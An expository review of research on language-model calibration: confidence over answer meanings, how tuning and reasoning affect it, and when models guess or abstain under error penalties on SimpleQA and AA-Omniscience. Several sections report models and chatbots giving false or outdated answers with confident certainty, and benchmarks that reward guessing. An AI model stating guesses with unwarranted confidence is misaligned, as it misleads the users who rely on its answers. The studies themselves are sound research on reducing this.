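A model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of any single wording understates its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure confidence in the meaning of an answer. They prompt the model with five solved examples followed by the question, then sample 50 answers at temperature 1. For trivia, a second language model shortens full-sentence answers to a standard form and judges which answers mean the same thing. They take the share of samples in the largest group of answers with the same meaning as the model's confidence, and count the model as right if that group has the correct answer.

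Suppose the question is which planet William Herschel discovered in 1781, and the 50 answers are as follows.

| Answer | Count | Group | Share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Uranus" | 20 | Uranus | 70% |
| "It was Uranus" | 9 | Uranus | |
| "Herschel discovered Uranus" | 6 | Uranus | |
| "Neptune" | 11 | Neptune | 22% |
| "It was Saturn" | 4 | Saturn | 8% |

The model's confidence in Uranus is 70 percent, although its most common wording makes up only 40 percent of the samples. Uranus is correct, so the model counts as right on this question. Checking calibration means comparing confidence with accuracy over a dataset of such questions.

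This measure of confidence captures only agreement among samples. A model that gives the same false answer in all 50 samples has a confidence of 100 percent, regardless of the confidence level it would output if asked.

### The errors of base models

Two of the four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions. Kang and colleagues also used TriviaQA, and SimpleQA consists of short questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level math. Nakkiran and colleagues took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used examples in the prompt to get the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the math datasets only, after step-by-step reasoning.

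When base models answered directly, nearly all of them were well calibrated on all four datasets. Whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence made little difference. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest ones, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy.

The result for small models on hard questions is evidence that base models spread their probability across answers when they don't know the right one. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if a small base model is calibrated but gets few SimpleQA questions right, its 50 samples must usually disagree.

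The table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on the competition problems (0.02 is two percentage points).

| Parameters | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, phrase | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
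| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

### Why training should remove miscalibration

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token, and the loss has no term for the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration over the meanings of answers with a three-step argument, but they fully prove only one of the steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of the following kind lowers its expected loss, a condition they call local loss optimality. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the model's most likely answer by some factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues use the same kind of rescaling for their calibration gap δ, but here the factor can differ at each level of confidence. For example, suppose a model is right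 on 60 percent of the questions on which its confidence is 70 percent. On those questions, a factor of 0.643 changes 70 percent to 60 percent and lowers the expected loss by 0.023 nats per question. The theorem extends the result of Błasiok and colleagues that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its loss. It holds because the slope of the loss, before any adjustment, equals the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the loss is convex in the logarithm of the factor, so if the slope is zero, the loss is already at its minimum.

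They also prove an approximate version. For log loss, it implies that when the calibration error is ε, some adjustment to the predictions would lower the loss by at least 2ε². With an error of 0.10, the adjustment would lower the loss by at least 0.02 nats, but with an error of 0.02, the reduction may be as small as 0.0008 nats. Training on log loss therefore clearly rewards removing large errors but barely rewards removing the last few percentage points.

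The second step assumes that a base model has already made every adjustment that is easy for it to learn. A theorem about simpler networks supports this assumption. If a small network can represent the adjustments, then they can barely improve a slightly larger network that has been trained to the lowest possible loss. But real training may not reach the lowest possible loss. The assumption also has to hold on trivia questions in particular, which make up only a small part of the pretraining text.

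Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers stop training language models before the loss on held-out text rises, but often train image classifiers past that point to improve accuracy, which can make the classifiers overconfident.

### Adjusting an answer one word at a time

The third step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model can lower the probability of an answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. For each possible next word, let g be the chance that the finished answer will belong to the largest group if that word comes next, and let s be the multiplier. The adjusted probability of the word is proportional to

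(old probability) × [1 + (s − 1) g].

Suppose the answer about Herschel's planet can begin with "Uranus", "It" or the name of another planet, and the multiplier is again 0.643.

| First word | Old probability | g | Factor | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Uranus" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "It" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Another planet | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

After "It was", the same formula lowers the probability of "Uranus" from 0.70 to 0.60. The total for Uranus is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60, as intended.

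To make this adjustment, the network needs an estimate of its confidence before it writes the first word, because otherwise it could not apply the correction for 70 percent. It also needs an estimate of where each word would lead, but it does not need the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small, shallow circuit added to the network could make the adjustment, given these estimates as inputs. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but they do not prove that gradient descent would find it.

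If the argument is right, a base model should be calibrated on questions for which it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. This prediction can be tested without knowing any correct answers. Researchers added a small set of trainable parameters to five Qwen2.5 base models and, for all three response styles on GSM8K, trained these parameters to output, right after the question, the answers that the original model would eventually give. The models that were hardest to predict in this way also had the largest calibration errors. Most of these models reasoned before answering, so the test gives more evidence about the difference between reasoning and direct answers than about differences among direct answers.

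### Reasoning before answering

When a base model works through a hard math problem in writing, it usually cannot predict its final answer at the start, since otherwise it would not need the written steps. It therefore lacks the estimates it would need to adjust its early tokens. By the end, the steps already determine the answer, so it is too late to adjust. After "48 + 24 =", for instance, the model could reduce its confidence in 72 only by writing a number that contradicts its own sum.

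In the Qwen3 table, reasoning raised the calibration error of base models from about 0.02 to about 0.20, and the models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common final answer was almost always correct, but its share of the samples was much lower than that accuracy. For example, 30 of 50 attempts might reach 72, while slips in the other 20 lead to various other numbers. The model's confidence would then be 60 percent, even though its most common answer to such a question is almost always right.

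These experiments tested reasoning only on math, so they don't show how it affects confidence about facts. Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that the corpus lacks, but it might lead a model to settle on one date. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, notes that earlier evidence for calibration over meanings came from short, single-step answers.

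### What instruction training changes

Earlier studies had reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback damages calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter whose probability is easy to read off. Nakkiran and colleagues cite two of them, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), whose measurements Kalai and colleagues reproduced. The 2022 paper also found that larger models were better calibrated, a trend that Nakkiran and colleagues did not find for open-ended answers.

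In the paper's own tests, many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated on open-ended questions, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example responses with cross-entropy loss, and one that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the responses that judges preferred over the ones they rejected. The third was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, which applies only to training with a loss such as log loss, but it is evidence from only one family of models. The preprint attributed the miscalibration to reinforcement learning, while the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 attributes it to instruction tuning in general.

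Some of the very large errors in the Qwen3 table may be artifacts. An error of 0.95 requires the model to be almost certain of its answers and right at most one time in twenty. By default, the tuned Qwen3 models begin their responses with a marker that opens a reasoning block. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) found that the smallest of these models gives the marker a probability of 0.99965 as its first token. If the evaluation program treated the marker as the answer, all 50 samples would give the same wrong answer.

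### Asking for a random choice

Asking a model for a random number tests more directly whether it can spread its probability evenly, because every number in the range is equally acceptable. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked three instruction-tuned models for a random number between 1 and 10, a thousand times each. Gemma and Llama 2 answered 5 more than 60 percent of the time, and no model produced all ten numbers. Asked for a random English first name, Gemma answered "Anya" about 40 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 American babies' names contained 714 different names, while the models produced between 129 and 225.

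Newer assistants have the same problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a number from 1 to 10 answered 7 in 97 percent of attempts, and asked for one from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models can produce fairly random numbers by running code or writing out the steps of a random number generator. That randomness comes from the procedure, so it is little evidence of how the model spreads its own probability.

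To compare base and tuned models, Ansari calculated the probabilities instead of sampling. The figure for each number includes the probability that the model stops after it, because otherwise the figure for "1" would include every answer that begins with 1. The table shows the results for numbers from 1 to 30. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even, with a maximum of 0.967.

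| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favorite, base | Favorite, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |

OLMo 2's base model spread its probability almost evenly. Its most likely number had a probability of 4.5 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in an exactly even spread. In all 15 pairs of models, the distribution was less even after tuning. Gemma 3's tuned model gave 17 a probability of almost exactly 1, though its base model had given 17 slightly less than an even share. The decoding rule did not cause the unevenness, since cutting off improbable tokens in the usual way changed the distributions only slightly.

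The base models that choose numbers unevenly may still be well calibrated. Maximum likelihood trains them to predict text, and people who name a number "at random" do not choose evenly. Ansari cites surveys in which 28 percent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. A base model that has learned this habit from its corpus would also favor 7, and would accurately predict what people write. Zhang and colleagues mention that GPT-2 gives a far from even distribution when it continues a sentence about rolling a 20-sided die. This might be because writers probably mention some rolls more than others.

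Log loss can also restore the even spread after tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their three models with this loss on all ten numbers, weighted equally. The entropy of the answers, which can be at most 2.30 nats for ten options, rose from 1.07–1.88 nats to 2.28–2.30. They trained only a small part of each model, less than 0.1 percent of the parameters. Models trained on several such tasks also gave more varied answers on a task left out of the training, such as naming a random fruit.

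These experiments show that some base models can represent a nearly even spread over 30 options, and that tuning can replace it with unjustified near-certainty. They do not show how either kind of model handles an unseen fact, because the prompt allows any number, whereas a question about a birthday implies one correct date. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday suggest that an assistant can vary its answers to a factual question more than the tuned models vary their random numbers.

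### Unseen questions in a trivia average

Trivia writers choose facts that somebody has published, so a large corpus probably contains the answers to most questions in TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Suppose only 2 percent of the questions in a set are unseen, and a base model gives a false answer to each with 98 percent confidence. Those questions would add at most about 0.02 to the overall calibration error, which is about as large as the errors of the Qwen3 base models in the table. A model could therefore have an error this small and still be extremely overconfident about every unseen question.

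A set made up entirely of unseen birthdays would be a much stricter test. Whatever date a model favors for such a person is right one time in 365, so a calibrated model would give its top date a probability of 1/365. No other date could have more than that, and the 365 probabilities add up to 1, so each would have to be exactly 1/365. On ordinary trivia, calibration of the top answer is a much weaker condition, because the model can divide its remaining probability in any way. In the example about Herschel, swapping the probabilities of Neptune and Saturn would not change the measurement. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their mechanism to make the whole distribution calibrated, because there are too many possible adjustments for a model to learn.

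Fifty samples would be too few to measure a model's confidence about a birthday it has not seen. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, some date will usually appear twice among 50 answers, giving a measured confidence of 4 percent, about 15 times the true value. A model that gave one date 4 percent and spread the rest evenly would often produce the same count. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analyze this bias in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. It arises because the same samples both select the top answer and measure its share. They correct it by selecting the answer with one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. For an even spread over 365 dates, the share in the second batch averages 1/365, although measuring it precisely would take thousands of samples per question, or many questions.

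The theory suggests when calibration should extend to unseen questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model will be calibrated on two kinds of question at once if it can easily tell them apart. It can easily do so with TriviaQA questions and math problems, which look very different. But a question about an obscure person differs from one about a famous person only in the name, so the model would have to detect that the name is unfamiliar. The language models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned learned to detect unfamiliarity, but the network trained on invented biographies did so only partially and was overconfident about people it had not seen in training.

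To obtain questions whose answers appear in no corpus, Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, created more than 60,000 names, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining parts of real terms and titles. They discarded any that occurred in the 2.3 trillion tokens of Dolma, and asked 21 models questions such as when or where the event took place. Gemma 3 12B answered instead of abstaining 73.3 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 7.3 percent of the time. Models abstained less often when the question assumed that the named thing existed.

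All 21 models were instruction-tuned, however, and Jung and Gonen recorded only whether each response abstained. A model that always dated the invented strike to 1912 would receive the same score as one that gave a different year each time. One of the models was a tuned version of OLMo 7B, whose developers pretrained it on Dolma. The base version of OLMo 7B would be a good candidate for repeated sampling because researchers can check directly that Dolma never mentions the names.

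## Guessing or abstaining: four frontier models on SimpleQA

A model's probabilities alone do not determine whether it answers a question or abstains. Suppose a base model, asked about a birthday it has not seen, gives "I don't know" a probability of 2 percent and spreads the other 98 percent evenly over the dates. "I don't know" is then more than seven times as probable as any single date, but sampling produces a date 98 percent of the time. Greedy decoding also produces a date, because about a third of the dates begin with the digit 1, which makes that digit a far more probable first token than "I".

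The 2 percent reflects how often similar texts contain an abstention, not how unsure the model is about the date. Making a model abstain when it is unsure takes a further rule, which a program can apply to the model's outputs or the model can learn in training.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns on average

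p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). A model that wants the best average score should answer above this threshold and abstain below it. The table applies the rule to an unseen birthday, where p is 1/365.

| Cost of an error, L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score of a birthday guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 |
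| 3 | 75% | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 |

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0. Guessing a birthday at random then raises the expected score only if L is below 1/364. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 with rewards that correspond to an L of 1.5, so their threshold for answering is 60 percent. An equivalent scheme gives 0 for errors and L/(1 + L) for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

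The p in the rule is the real chance of being right, but a model can use only its own estimate. If it puts 98 percent on one date for a person it has never seen, it will answer at every penalty in the table and nearly always be wrong. The rule therefore prevents false answers when the model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but not when the model is overconfident.

### Accuracy as a reward for guessing

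Accuracy is the case L = 0, where wrong answers and abstentions both score zero. On 10,000 unseen birthdays, a model that always guesses gets about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, while a model that always abstains gets none right, so the guesser has higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever a model believes about the possible answers, if abstaining scores zero and at least one answer has some chance of scoring 1.

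They also reviewed ten evaluations from popular leaderboards. Only WildBench, which uses real user chats, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its ten-point scale may still favor a false answer over such an admission. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations.

Results from two small OpenAI models show how accuracy can mislead. Kalai and colleagues tested the models on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with a statement that errors would not be penalized.

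| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model once the prompt invited guesses. It answered another 61.7 percent of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so only about 9 percent of the additional answers were right. With a penalty above about 0.1 points per wrong answer, it would score higher by abstaining on those questions. Its abstention rate varies between test runs, however. Kalai and colleagues reported a rate of 52 percent in OpenAI's 2025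 announcement of their work.

### The experiment with four models

The main experiment tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The instructions for rerunning the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so the GPT-5 figures may come from the later model.) Each model answered every question twice, and its unaided score is the average over both answers. In the other condition, the model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program output the first answer, and otherwise "I don't know".

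The researchers also tested the model with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. Without the rule, the model saw only the question, and the researchers scored the same set of answers at each penalty. With it, the prompt stated the credit for abstaining that corresponds to an L of 0, 1, 3 or 9. GPT-5's average scores at the two lowest penalties were as follows.

| GPT-5 | Scoring unstated, L = 0 | Scoring unstated, L = 1 | Scoring stated, L = 0 | Scoring stated, L = 1 |
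| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| With agreement check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The score at L = 0 is accuracy. When the scoring was not stated, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty when the scoring was stated. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend adding such statements to existing benchmarks, so that reducing hallucination no longer lowers a model's main score.

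The evidence for this is weaker at L = 0 than at the higher penalties, because abstaining is pointless there and the program instead asked the model to choose the better of its two answers. The rise from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore reflects a slight benefit from a second attempt rather than from abstaining.

When the scoring is unstated, a model's error rate is its score at L = 0 minus its score at L = 1. For GPT-5 this is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44. The same subtraction gives approximate error rates for all four models.

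| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered GPT-5's rate of wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its rate of right answers by 7, so about four in five of the withheld answers were wrong.

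The models abstained more when the prompt offered more credit for it, but prompting alone did not get them to apply the threshold, and they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero even though the prompt stated the scoring, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have scored higher. A score below zero at L = 3 means that the model got fewer than three in four of the questions it attempted right.

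### What agreement between samples detects

If a model gives candidate answer i a probability of qᵢ, two independent samples agree with probability Σ qᵢ². For an unseen birthday, the candidates are the possible dates.

| Probability on the favorite date | Chance that two samples agree | Chance of outputting a wrong date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/365 (no favorite) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
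| 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 98% |

Without the check, the chance of a wrong date is 99.7 percent in every row. The check removes nearly all errors when the model spreads its probability evenly across dates, and almost none when it is nearly certain of one date. Requiring five samples to agree would reduce the chance that the model answers at all to about 3 percent in the third row, but it would still be 95 percent in the last row. With more samples, we can measure the model's confidence more precisely, but we still can't tell whether that confidence is justified.

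On SimpleQA, about a third of the errors of Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok remained after the check. Some of these must be chance agreements between moderately likely answers, and the rest are false answers that the model gives consistently. About two thirds of Claude's errors remained, perhaps because Claude had abstained on many of the questions where its answers would have varied. The answers to SimpleQA questions are published, so these proportions may differ for facts that no corpus contains.

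The check also discards some right answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 70 percent, two samples are both right only 49 percent of the time. At L = 1 the model should always answer such a question, but the check makes it abstain about half the time. A program could avoid this by estimating the model's confidence from many samples, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, and comparing it with L/(1 + L). This works only if the model is calibrated, and post-training often makes calibration worse.

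### Abstention learned from the training text

Drawing several samples multiplies the computation needed for each answer, so a model that had learned to abstain would need less. Developers can try to teach abstention by training the model on a corpus written to include examples of it. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Pleias and several universities, describes such a corpus, called SYNTH. Language models wrote its nearly 80 billion tokens, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Models train on it in a single stage of next-token prediction, with no separate post-training.

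Most of the corpus consists of questions about the articles, with reasoning and answers. Twenty percent of these questions are absurd, ambiguous or otherwise unsuited to a confident answer, and are paired with a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The researchers included them because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer everything.

Their largest model has 13 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. They asked it "What do you know about ...?" for 500 subjects from the corpus and 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles the corpus left out. The model abstained on 20 percent of the subjects it had trained on and 67 percent of the others. When it answered, they checked its claims against the subject's Wikipedia article. Of the claims that the articles either supported or contradicted, 82 percent were supported for subjects in the corpus and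 62 percent for the held-out subjects.

So cross-entropy training alone can produce a model that abstains much more on unfamiliar subjects, though it also abstains on some familiar ones. OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on web text, abstained on only 7 percent of the held-out subjects. But its claims about them were right 81 percent of the time, probably because the web covers most of these subjects. Its low abstention rate is therefore not evidence that it fails to abstain when it lacks knowledge.

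It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the refusals, since the two models differ in many other ways. Training a second model on SYNTH without the refusals would give a cleaner comparison. Kang and colleagues found that "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions did not teach Llama 2 to abstain on unfamiliar ones. SYNTH's refusals instead answer badly posed questions about subjects in the corpus, and the model apparently generalized from these to questions about unknown subjects.

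SYNTH's reasoning text also contains symbols that mark steps as certain or uncertain. In the largest model, 50 percent of claims on average had support when the certain symbols outnumbered the uncertain ones, and 41 percent when they did not. This difference is in the expected direction, but it is too small for a program to use the symbols alone to decide when to abstain. A model with 56 million parameters showed no difference in support, though it made slightly fewer claims when uncertain symbols outnumbered certain ones (10.6 per subject, compared with 11.7).

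### Whether models register that a name is unfamiliar

To abstain on questions about unfamiliar people, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes their names from familiar ones. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* looked for one in the Pythia base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained a linear classifier to tell real names from invented ones using each model's internal state at the last token of the name. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was above 0.9, meaning that it would rank a random pair of one real and one invented name correctly more than nine times in ten. The signal was strongest just before the middle layers.

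Another language model had written the invented names, so the classifier may have relied partly on their style. The researchers tried to limit this by asking for names with a similar background to the real ones, such as Australian-sounding names for Australians.

Despite this signal, the models usually completed a sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in" with a specific place, whether the name was real or invented. The paper's title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker says only what she has grounds for. If she didn't know the birthplace, she would say something vaguer but true, such as "his hometown". Among prepared completions, larger models assigned a higher probability to a false specific one than to a true vague one. The smallest models did the reverse, possibly because the vague completions consist of common words.

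Training with log loss does little to make base models give vaguer completions when a name is unfamiliar. In ordinary text, a place name usually follows "was born in", even for a person the corpus mentions only once. A model that detects an unfamiliar name can lower its loss by spreading its probability over many places, but not by switching to vague phrases that writers seldom use. The experiment measured how specific the completions were, not whether the models spread their probability more widely for invented names.

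### Results from late 2026

Newer models abstain much more effectively than the four in the SimpleQA experiment, at least on one benchmark. In November 2025, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule with L = 1. The best models at the time scored only slightly above zero. In the autumn 2026 results of *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

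Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Its score of 46 implies that it answered 22 percent of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 10 percent. Carbon answered wrongly on 11 percent of the questions it did not get right. Together with its score, this implies that it got about 59 percent of all questions right and 5 percent wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to 37 percent. The same answers would earn very different scores if the penalty for wrong answers changed.

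| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 recalls more facts and Carbon is better at withholding false answers, so which model is better depends on how much an error matters. Carbon's score stays above zero even at L = 9, unlike the scores of the four models tested on SimpleQA, although the two tests used different questions.

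Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get right. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4 percent. A model can have a low rate without much knowledge. An earlier version of the results page listed the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model can more easily identify the questions it can't answer. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence each time.

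Consumer chatbots still change their answers without signaling doubt. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news summary, the answers were generally right. But asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the chatbots gave right, outdated and false answers in the same confident tone.

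A user who asks a question once sees only one sample and cannot tell that the next might differ. Checking whether repeated answers agree could catch the changing football dates, but it would be less useful against an outdated answer that a chatbot gives consistently. In September, for example, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, weeks after Andy Burnham had taken over. An event after a model's training data ends creates an unseen question, but the model can still give the old answer nearly all the probability because the training data supports it so well.

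### The case against error penalties

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A benchmark that states one therefore tests an uncommon situation, and a good score may not carry over to questions without one. GPT-5-mini left 63 percent of SimpleQA questions unanswered when it saw only the question and 1.5 percent when errors carried no penalty, so its behavior in one condition is a poor guide to its behavior in the other. Testing plain questions with a hidden penalty would be closer to real use, but the model would have to infer the penalty for an error, and the testers would have to decide whether it inferred correctly.

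No single penalty suits all users. Somebody trying to remember a film's title loses little from a wrong suggestion and may want the model's best guess, which corresponds to a penalty L near zero. An error about an elevator's weight limit could be disastrous. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that subtracting one point per error sets a confidence threshold of 50 percent, which is too strict for some questions and too lenient for others.

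Treating every response as either an answer or an abstention also discards information. "I would guess 1912, but I'm not sure" may be more useful than either a bare "1912" or "I don't know", but a grader with three categories must count it as right, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues want evaluations to handle hedged answers.

Testing at many thresholds recovers some of this information. Suppose abstaining earns t, a right answer earns 1 and an error earns nothing, and the tester varies t evenly from 0 to 1. A model that acts as if its chance of being right were r answers whenever t is below r. If its real chance is p, its average score is

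rp + (1 − r²)/2,

which is highest at r = p. With p = 0.6, honest behavior earns 0.68, while answering at every threshold earns 0.60 and always abstaining earns 0.50. Averaged over all thresholds, this score is therefore strictly proper for the model's confidence in its answer, as log loss is for a whole distribution. But it takes no account of how the model spreads the rest of its probability over the other candidates.
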